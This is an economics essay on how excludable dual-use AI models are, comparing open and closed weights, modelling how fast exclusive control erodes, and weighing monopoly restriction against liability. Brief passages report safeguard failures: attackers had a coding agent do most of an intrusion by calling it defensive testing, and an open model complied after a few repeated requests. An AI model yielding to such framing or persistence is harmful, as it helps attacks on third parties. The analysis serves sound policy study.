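# Excludability and the Diffusion of Dual-Use AI Capabilities

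## What it means for a technology to be excludable

In economics, a good is excludable when its holder can prevent others from using it. A cinema is excludable because staff can turn away anyone without a ticket, but a street light is not, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. Whether an AI model is excludable depends on how its developer releases it. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can still turn a user away later. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can download a copy and run it, and the developer can no longer stop them.

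The difference matters for diffusion, the spread of a capability to people whom its first holder did not choose. Diffusion is good for most software, but it is less clearly good for a model that can find security flaws in other people's programs, because attackers can use those findings as well as defenders can.

### Rivalry, exclusion and the four kinds of good

Economists pair excludability with rivalry. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. A good can have both properties, either one, or neither, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives standard examples of all four combinations. Food is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Fish stocks are a common-pool resource because they are rival, but nobody can easily keep other boats away from them. A film in a cinema is a club good because it is excludable and, until the seats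 run out, non-rival. National defence is a public good, neither rival nor excludable.

Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper, the usual starting point for this theory, defined a collective good by non-rivalry alone, meaning that each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The exclusion test came from Richard Musgrave, who argued in 1941 that people will contribute as little as they can to a service once they know they can't be shut out of it. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Musgrave was also the first to define public goods by both criteria, in 1969, and the four-cell table followed in 1973. A good is excludable if someone can refuse an extra user, even if the good is non-rival and serving that user would cost nothing.

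Excludability and rivalry both come in degrees, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) stresses, and excludability can change while the good stays the same. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology now lets broadcasters restrict who can listen. Cars are private goods only as long as locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a theory of economic growth on this asymmetry. Romer wrote that rivalry is a purely technological attribute, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. A law against copying or encryption can make a computer program's code excludable. In his worked example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another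 100 workers, but not a second design. If A stands for the design and X for the rival inputs, output F satisfies F(A, kX) = k·F(A, X) for any multiple k. If the firm doubles the rival inputs and also improves the design, output more than doubles.

If the firm sold its disks at the cost of making one more, the revenue would cover only the factory and the wages, leaving nothing to pay for the 10,000 hours of design work. A profit-seeking firm will therefore pay for design work only if it can at least partly prevent others from using the design freely and can charge more than the cost of production. Romer calls such a design a non-rival, partially excludable good.

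The weights of a large AI model are non-rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. The computing power that runs the model is rival, however, because a processor busy with one user's request has less capacity for the next.

### Secrecy, ownership and market power

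A technology can be excludable without being secret. Anyone with an account can see what a served model does, and the developer may have described its design at length, but customers never receive the weights. A patent is an even clearer example, since the inventor publishes the method and the law still bars others from using it. Keeping a technology secret, meanwhile, does not stop a rival who works out the same thing alone from using it.

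Legal ownership is also a poor guide to excludability. Romer gives the example of a space in a shopping-centre car park, which clearly has an owner but is effectively non-excludable because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Open-weight models are similar. They often come with licences, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes the release of weights as irreversible, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict or block access. A licence may restrain a company with assets to lose, but it will do little to restrain a criminal group.

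Market power, the ability to hold a price above cost, requires excludability, but excludability does not guarantee it. A baker can refuse bread to anyone who does not pay, but cannot charge double if there is another bakery next door. Substitutes limit the seller's price. In AI, these are other models or routes that give a user an adequate version of the same capability. Nagle and Yue, whose research MIT Sloan summarises, describe this effect in AI. Anyone may host an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing, while the few suppliers of closed models can add high markups. A closed model with a dozen equally good competitors would still be excludable, but its owner could charge little more than the hosts of open models do.

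### Four technologies compared

| Technology | Rival? | Excludable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Largely | The material is physical, traceable and hard to make |
| Published laboratory method | No | No | Readers keep what they have learnt |
| Model served from a data centre | Weights no, computing power yes | Yes | Every request passes through the operator's machines |
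| Downloadable model | Weights no, computing power yes | Weights no, computing power partly | Copies lie beyond the developer's reach |

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares nuclear technology with biology and information technology. Nuclear technology is the favourable case for exclusion because governments broadly agree that access needs restricting, and investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin. There have been few major violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although sanctions did not stop North Korea. But exclusion depends partly on precision tools being scarce, and Robert Rosner warns in the volume's preface that such tools have become commodity products.

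Once a journal publishes a laboratory method, the controller has almost nothing left to withhold, because no authority can take the knowledge back from readers. Rosner reports considerable opposition among biologists to limits on sharing research findings. Some obstacles remain, because people still need materials, equipment and practical skill to use the method. Romer's distinction explains why skill stays scarce even when the instructions are freely available. A written design is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once, but a skilled person can work in only one place at a time.

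According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model in a data centre can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards (the measures that reduce harmful use), investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

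A recent example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented on 16 July 2026, with the full weights to follow by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that British and American government evaluators found its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Using the weights is harder than downloading them. Even at four bits per parameter, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary laptop has. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls weights alone "inert", usable only by those with the capital, computing power and engineering to deploy them. These requirements reduce the number of users, but they don't let Moonshot choose who those users are.

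*The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects, and that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and that the government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000. The analogy fits the weights better than their use, because encryption ran on any personal computer and the largest open models do not.

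A gated release is a halfway arrangement in which the developer gives the weights to approved parties under contract. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes this as a club good. How excludable the model remains depends on the least careful of these parties.

### Who can exclude in AI

Parties other than the developer can also keep someone from using an AI model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control. At least four of those parties can exclude a user.

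The developer can withhold the weights, a customer's account, or a particular function, for instance by letting a model explain a security flaw but not write the program that exploits it. The cloud host can withhold the data-centre machines that run the model. That may be enough to block access to a closed model, but if the model is open, customers the host turns away can go to another host.

The chip supplier can withhold future computing power, but not the chips it has already sold. Withholding is a real choice at present because the leading suppliers do not simply sell to the highest bidder. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes how the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC ration orders instead of raising prices until demand falls to meet supply. AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025 and are projected to take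 90 per cent in 2027.

The state can withhold permission. Woodward and Rogoyski trace how American export controls expanded from chips to models, beginning with advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025 the government extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but the next administration rescinded that rule in May. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person. This was the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

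Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order gave no details of the security concern and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff. A senior official cited in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and international access to Fable returned only on 1 July. The power to exclude can thus be great but imprecise, since the government wanted to exclude one group and the only available means excluded all users.

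Any of the four can block a use, so none can guarantee it alone. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer block a use, and the others can do so only through hardware or through people and firms within reach of the law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore recommends moving governance to the hardware layer.

### Dual use, external harm and the motive to prevent it

Official definitions of dual use mostly contrast civil with military purposes. Harris quotes European and American rules that do this, along with a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on biology that instead contrasts legitimate use with misuse for bioterrorism. The civil–military distinction helps little with AI, since a criminal hacking a hospital serves neither purpose. A dual-use capability is better understood as an ability that serves both harmful ends and protective or productive ones.

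Vulnerability discovery is the clearest example. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A model that finds one produces the same knowledge for whoever asked, which a maintainer can use to write a patch and an intruder can use to get in. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case of each. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for a repair. Only attackers had known about the flaw. Two months later Anthropic detected that a group was using Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and it attributed the group to the Chinese state. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing, so the content of a request may not reveal whether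 it comes from an attacker or a defender.

The damage in such cases is mostly external harm, meaning that it falls on people who neither buy nor sell the model's services, such as patients affected by an intruder's attack. Benefits spill over too, because a patch to a free software library protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of the model that found the flaw.

These spillovers weaken the usual case against excluding people from non-rival goods. In Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan states the orthodox view that, once a pure public good exists, excluding anyone is inefficient because serving additional consumers costs nothing. But an additional user of a dual-use model may seriously harm a stranger, even if serving that user costs the supplier almost nothing.

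Suppose a security firm gains 10 from using a model and causes external harm of 2 through its mistakes, while an extortion gang gains 5 and causes harm of 40. If both use the model, society is worse off by 27, or by 32 if the gang's gain is not counted. If only the firm uses it, society is better off by 8. With open weights, nobody can choose the better outcome, because each user considers only its own gain and the developer can no longer restrict access. A party that controls access can choose that outcome but may still not do so. If it can charge each user its full gain and bears only a tenth of the external harm, through liability, reputation or regulation, it earns 9.8 from serving the firm and 1 from serving the gang, so it serves both.

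The same owner can also be too cautious. A volunteer who repairs free software pays the owner little, and the benefit of the repairs goes to strangers, but one embarrassing incident would hurt the owner. The owner therefore seems to lose little by refusing access. Controlling access lets the owner weigh harm against benefit, which nobody has the power to do when a technology spreads freely, but most of the harm and benefit falls on other people, so the owner has little reason to count it.

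Besides misjudging the balance, a provider can misuse its position in other ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists surveillance, discriminatory denial, censorship, sudden withdrawal and political capture among the risks on the provider's side, and notes that its own model of controlled access does not represent them separately. Open weights protect users from several of these risks. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, people can run open models on their own devices and keep sensitive data there, adapt them to neglected languages, and test them without asking the developer. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. A firm with a local copy of an open model could not be cut off in this way.

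### Language models as quasi-public goods

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes treating language models as quasi-public goods, neither fully private nor fully public. Its Public Goods Index is a weighted average of a model's scores for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net externalities (spillover benefits minus spillover harms). With equal weights and data from 2022 to 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama ranks first at 0.767, followed by Alibaba's Qwen at 0.633 and the closed models Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383). Among OpenAI's models, the index falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4. The paper concludes that firms choose more exclusion than is good for society, and it recommends subsidies for openness and regulation that tightens as a model's index falls.

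The central idea is sound. How public a model is depends largely on its owner's strategy, and OpenAI's history supports this. The paper's index is much weaker. It counts downloads as "user load", so Qwen's 40 million downloads lower its non-rivalry score to 0.30, below ChatGPT's 0.50, although one person's copy of a file doesn't slow anyone else's. Llama's lead over Qwen comes entirely from that component. The non-excludability score includes price, which gives closed services credit for a free tier that their owners could end at any time. The paper reports that open models keep the top two places in over 95 per cent of alternative weightings. Yet with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, all within the tested range, the published scores put Claude at 0.65 and Qwen at 0.53.

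The paper's model has a deeper problem when applied to dual-use capabilities. Harm in the model grows with a model's usage and market share and shrinks with its owner's spending on safety, but it does not depend on openness. Exclusion raises prices and reduces beneficial spillovers but never directly keeps a dangerous user out, so the finding that firms exclude too much is close to an assumption. If exclusion could prevent some harm, firms might exclude too much or too little. The omission may also show in the paper's policy simulation, which uses assumed parameters. Subsidies for open models raise the paper's measure of welfare by 2.5 per cent over the baseline, while a tax on harmful spillovers raises it by 11.1 per cent.

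## How long one party's control lasts

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse access, but the refusal only matters while the people it excludes have no alternative. Control can end because the developer loses hold of the model, as when someone steals the weights, or because an excluded person finds a substitute. The loss rate λ is the yearly rate at which either happens. If λ is constant, control lasts 1/λ years on average, so a loss rate of 2 a year means an average of six months of control.

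### Five routes by which control ends

Other developers may build the same capability on their own. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), entry barriers are high at the frontier, where only a few firms can afford the very large training costs, but lower and still falling for anyone reproducing an existing capability. Follow-up models can come quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the additional training a developer gives a model after the first long run on general text. Z.ai kept the same base model, so it did not have to repeat that first run.

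A second developer that keeps its model closed may still deny access to the same people as the first, but if it publishes the weights, nobody can deny them access. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Theft gives the thief the model's weights directly. A thief who passes them on has in effect published them, but a state that steals a model may well keep it to itself. In that case, the original holder can no longer exclude that state but still excludes everyone else. λ is therefore always specific to a particular excluded actor or group, and it may differ between attackers and defenders.

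A developer can also train its own model on the answers of another developer's model, a technique called distillation. This requires many queries but no access to the weights. An article in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have not changed the incentive to do this, because a laboratory that does so avoids much of the computing, engineering and safety cost of the original model. The article recommends that the American government respond with trade restrictions and sanctions. The think tank IFP asks Congress and several federal agencies to help the industry counter the practice.

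Finally, a customer with a legitimate account can sell access to people the developer would have refused. This is the only one of the five losses that the developer can easily reverse, because the requests still pass through its machines and it can close the account once it notices the resale.

### Adding the rates

Suppose route i ends control at the yearly rate λᵢ. Over a very short period dt, control survives that route with probability 1 − λᵢdt. If the routes are independent, the probability of surviving all of them is the product of these terms, which is approximately 1 − (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)dt. The total rate λ is therefore the sum of the individual rates, and the probability that control still holds after t years is e^(−λt).

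The following rates are invented, but they show how the addition works.

| Route | Yearly rate | Expected wait if it were the only route |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's open release | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Training on outputs | 0.5 | 24 months |
| Independent development, kept closed | 0.3 | 40 months |
| Resold access | 0.3 | 40 months |
| Theft | 0.1 | 10 years |
| All five together | 2.0 | 6 months |

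Each route in the table has an expected wait of at least 15 months, but the expected time until any one of them ends the owner's control is only six months. The probability that control lasts a full year is e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

The sum can also be used to compare precautions. Perfect security against theft would lower λ from 2.0 to 1.9 and extend the expected wait by about ten days. Preventing the rival's release would extend it from six months to ten. Securing the weights may still be worth the money, because a thief may be more dangerous than the average downloader, but it does little to prolong control while the capability can spread faster by other routes.

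Two assumptions in this calculation are doubtful. The first is that the routes are independent. A company that trains on another model's outputs and then publishes the result has used two routes to produce one loss, and adding both rates counts that loss twice. The second is that closing one route leaves the rates of the others unchanged. A thief stopped by better security may try distillation instead, so closing a route reduces λ by less than that route's rate.

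The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant, so control that has lasted nineteen months is as likely to end in the next month as it was in its first. If the expected wait is six months, a constant rate gives a 39 per cent chance of losing control within three months. If rivals instead reliably take about six months to catch up, the average wait is the same, but the chance of losing control within three months is close to zero. The rate may also fall over time. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts leads that erode as rivals invest and imitate with leads that reinforce themselves, and it treats artificial general intelligence as a possible source of the second kind. Most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities, however, suggests that the rate rises as imitation gets cheaper.

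### Why enforcement gets harder every year

Sytsma (2026) gives a reason for the rise in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The report models a regime, meaning any set of rules and controls meant to keep a dangerous capability away from untrustworthy actors. The regime starts when someone demonstrates the capability at the frontier. After that, the cost of reproducing the capability tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

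An actor wants the capability once its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it, so more actors want it as the cost falls. The regime tolerates only a certain amount of access, and enforcement has to block the demand beyond that. Whether the regime lasts depends on whether it can sustain the necessary enforcement as demand grows.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the cost of acquisition starts at $100 million and halves every year, and that the number of interested actors doubles each time the cost halves. The regime tolerates ten of these actors, spends $1 million a year to keep out each of the others, and has a budget of $50 million.

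| Year | Cost of acquisition | Actors who want the capability | Actors to keep out | Enforcement bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $50 million | 20 | 10 | $10 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 40 | 30 | $30 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 80 | 70 | $70 million |
| 4 | $6.25 million | 160 | 150 | $150 million |

The regime fails in year 3, although nobody has changed a rule or cut a budget. Sytsma's report also concludes that controls can weaken while policy stays the same. The growing number of excluded actors in the table also raises the loss rate, λ, because rates add across actors just as they add across routes. If each excluded actor has a 2 per cent yearly chance of getting through, λ rises from 0.2 in year 1 to 3.0 in year 4.

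In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The report recommends two kinds of measure. Export controls and rules for cloud access raise the cost of acquisition. In the example, controls that doubled the cost in every year would delay demand by one year, so the regime would fail in year 4 instead of year 3. If the cost falls at a yearly rate g, multiplying it by m delays demand by ln(m)/g years. When the cost halves every year, even a tenfold increase delays demand by only 3.3 years. These measures also work only on actors near the margin. An actor that values the capability at $500 million will still buy it if the cost rises from $100 million to $200 million.

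The other kind of measure is enforcement whose cost grows more slowly than the number of actors. If enforcement in the example cost $3 million times the square root of the number of actors to keep out, it would cost about $25 million in year 3 and $37 million in year 4, and would not exceed the budget until year 5. Watching a few large suppliers of computing power might work like this, because one supplier serves many customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* only partly supports this idea. It describes large-scale computing as partly observable, but notes that people can copy weights instantly and conceal training runs.

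The example would also turn out differently if the cost stopped falling or if the regime could safely tolerate more users. Policy has little influence over the fall in cost because better hardware and algorithms mostly come from people who have no interest in the dangerous use. Sytsma therefore treats controls as a way to delay diffusion, and would use the delay to build downstream defence, which is protection outside the model.

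How much of the time a government can use depends on when it notices the capability. *How powerful AI gets cheap* says that the speed of progress may catch American and Chinese officials by surprise, but it also expects that security agencies would find it hard to leave a strategically important capability in private hands once somebody had demonstrated it. In Sytsma's model, the cost of copying starts to fall once a capability is demonstrated, so a government that waits for proof has already begun to use up its time.

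### Measured gaps between closed and open models

Nobody has good data on all five routes. The best evidence concerns open releases, where researchers can compare the release dates of a closed model and an open model that performs as well.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models reach a given level of capability an average of 3.5 months after the best closed ones, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a time level with the best closed model.

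In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the period from 1 January to 28 May, using a different method. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. The average did rise, but the interval around the first estimate includes the second, and the change of method alone could account for half a month.

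A measure of cyber skills is more informative about dual-use capabilities than a general index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first public estimate in July 2026, titled *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports two kinds of test. The first gives models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, was five months behind.

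The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

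The most recent figure is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. A separate study by Lyptus Research, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind.

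The table shows the loss rate each estimate implies if open releases were the only route and the rate was constant.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3.5 months | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | 3.0 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 3.0 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | About 1.7 |
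| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber tasks by length | 5.7 months | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | 1.7 to 2.0 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is real, because a developer can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months for general capability. The gap also depends on task length. GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier on AISI's short tasks than on its long simulated attacks, where one failed step can halt the attempt. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

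The rest comes from method, starting with the test for catching up. In May 2026 Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. This rule favours open models when scores are uncertain. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average gap grew from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. On the scores alone, the closed frontier had passed Kimi K2.6 at least five months before its release. Given the uncertainty in both scores, Kimi K2.6 may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

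Estimates also depend on whether the gap is measured only at release or every day. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI's daily method also counts the growth in the gap between open releases. Suppose an open model appears four months after the closed model it matches, and the next open model comes three months later. The gap at release is four months, but the daily gap grows from four months to seven before the next model narrows it, and averages five and a half. The gap at release matters most to an owner deciding whether to restrict a new model, while the daily average is more useful for estimating how far behind a typical user of open models is on a given day.

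The gap also depends on the budget for each attempt. Lyptus Research measured the length of task a model can handle, in the time a human would need. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. The length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens on the same model matched about ten months of progress, more than the whole measured lag. Someone with an older open model may therefore make up part of the gap by paying for more attempts, and the prices favour this. One run on AISI's range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But extra tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled on the range even though it had the same limit of 100 million tokens as the other models.

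AISI and Epoch AI measured different skills over different periods, which helps explain why AISI's cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 while Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly. The cyber estimates of July and October 2026 overlap, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. A lag of four to seven months fits all the recent cyber results if the comparison includes only models that outsiders could test.

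### Models that nobody outside has tested

Researchers measure published gaps from the date a closed model becomes available for testing, but its developer may already have had the capability for some time. If a company finishes a model in January, releases it in April and an open model matches it in August, the published gap is four months, but the company has had sole control for seven. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. A model that outsiders cannot test also has no score, so it is not counted in the frontier that researchers compare open models with.

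The gap measured on past models is also a poor guide to how long a developer will keep its lead after a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI describes as one of the largest advances in cyber capability since it began testing, was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. If open models stayed six to seven months behind the older trend, they would reach that level 13 or 14 months after April 2026, in the middle of 2027. They might get there sooner, because other developers now know that the jump is possible. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

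### When a match on a benchmark counts as a substitute

λ depends on when an excluded actor gets an adequate version of the capability, and equal benchmark scores are only a rough sign of that. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. This makes the true gap longer than the published one. AISI's ranges also lack active defenders and give no penalty for setting off alarms, so two models that do equally well there may not do equally well against a guarded network. The evaluators at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release. They still rated it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

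People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Someone with only such a card may therefore wait longer for a given capability than someone who can rent a data-centre machine.

An open model can also be an adequate substitute long before it matches the frontier, because many harmful uses need only a fixed level of skill. Once an open model reaches that level, the closed models' lead no longer protects anyone from those uses. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update. An attacker did not need the best closed model for this, though it may have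 been half a year ahead at the time.

Safeguards push in the same direction. A stronger closed model that refuses a criminal's request may be less useful to the criminal than a weaker open one that complies. Safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of open models, and V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied after a few more attempts. The stronger closed model is more useful to a legitimate security firm that has an account with the provider.

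Even an adequate model is seldom enough to cause harm by itself. Sytsma expects that the other inputs a harmful use requires may stay scarce, and therefore controllable, after models no longer are. These inputs vary with the harm. In the Firefox case, the attacker also needs victims who have not yet installed the update, and faster updating leaves fewer such victims, whichever model the attacker has.

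## Does a sole owner restrict too much or too little?

While its control lasts, the owner of a dual-use capability decides how many people may use it. A profit-seeking owner has an incentive to sell too little, because selling more means lowering the price, and an incentive to sell too much, because most of the harm falls on third parties. Either incentive can be stronger, so we can't tell from the profit motive alone whether an owner will restrict access too much or too little.

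### An illustration with one seller

In a hypothetical market, buyers want Q uses of a model when the price is P = 100 − Q. The most eager buyer would pay almost 100, and each additional buyer slightly less. Serving one use costs 10, and each use causes external harm of h.

If the capability diffuses freely, anyone can run the model at a cost of 10 per use. People keep using it until one more use is worth only 10 to them, which gives 90 uses. A sole owner that charges everyone the same price sells only 45 uses, at 55 each. To sell a 46th, it would have to lower the price to 54. It would earn 44 on that use after the cost of serving it, but lose 1 on each of the 45 uses it already sells, or 45 in total.

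A use benefits society if its value to the buyer exceeds the serving cost plus the harm, 10 + h. The best number of uses is therefore 90 − h. Neither the free users nor the owner takes h into account, so the free users choose 90 uses and the owner chooses 45, however harmful the model is.

Welfare here means the value of all uses to the users, minus the cost of serving those uses and the harm they do. Buyers' payments to the owner cancel out. Welfare is 4,050 − 90h under free diffusion, 3,037.5 − 45h under the sole owner and (90 − h)²/2 at the optimum.

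| Harm per use (h) | Best number of uses | Welfare, free diffusion (90 uses) | Welfare, sole owner (45 uses) | Welfare at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 4,050 | 3,037.5 | 4,050 |
| 22.5 | 67.5 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 2,278 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,350 | 1,687.5 | 1,800 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 67.5 | 22.5 | −2,025 | 0 | 253 |
| 80 | 10 | −3,150 | −562.5 | 50 |

Monopoly is better than free diffusion once the harm per use, h, exceeds 22.5. The owner still restricts too much until h reaches 45, where it sells the right amount, and restricts too little beyond that. When h is above 67.5, society would be better off if nobody released the model, but the owner would release it anyway because its profit is 2,025 at every level of harm. Zhang and Zhang's conclusion that firms exclude too much would therefore hold in this example only when h is below 45.

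The cut to 45 uses depends on the owner having no close competitor. If several firms had equally good closed models and bore none of the harm, together they would sell 90 uses at a price of 10, the same number as with open weights.

The totals also don't show who gains. The users' own gain is 4,050 under free diffusion but 1,012.5 under the sole owner, who takes another 2,025 as profit. At h = 30, monopoly raises total welfare even though it cuts the users' own gain by three quarters.

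### Making the owner pay for the harm

The standard remedy for external harm comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing each unit of pollution by the amount of damage that one more unit does. The polluter then counts that damage among its own costs. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, credit James Buchanan with first noting, in 1969, that this advice needs changing when the polluter is a monopolist. Pollution is a reason to reduce output, but a monopolist already produces too little. A government can't tell whether a tax would help without knowing how large each effect is. The textbook chapter *Non-Competitive Output Markets* (2023) describes Buchanan's work as an outright challenge to Pigou's view.

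Liability for harm works like Pigou's tax. If the owner bears a share χ of the external harm h from each use, each use costs it an extra χh, and it sells 45 − χh/2 uses. Suppose h is 30 and a new law makes the owner liable for all the harm, raising χ from 0 to 1. Sales fall from 45 to 30, although welfare is highest at 60. Welfare falls from 1,687.5 to 1,350, the same as under free diffusion.

Full liability always leads this owner to sell half the best number of uses. That can still be better than no liability if the harm is large. In the example, full liability gives higher welfare once h exceeds 60. At h = 80, the best number of uses is 10, and full liability cuts sales from 45 to 5 and raises welfare from −562.5 to 37.5.

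Most of the replies to Buchanan kept the tax and changed its size. According to Fullerton and Metcalf, Asch and Seneca worked out in 1976 when a tax equal to the damage raises or lowers welfare. They also found that a substantial number of American industries had both marked monopoly power and heavy pollution. In 1980 Misiolek derived the best tax for simple cases like this one, and Barnett did so for more general ones. The tax should be lower than the damage when a monopolist is already holding output down, and the reduction should be larger when buyers respond little to price.

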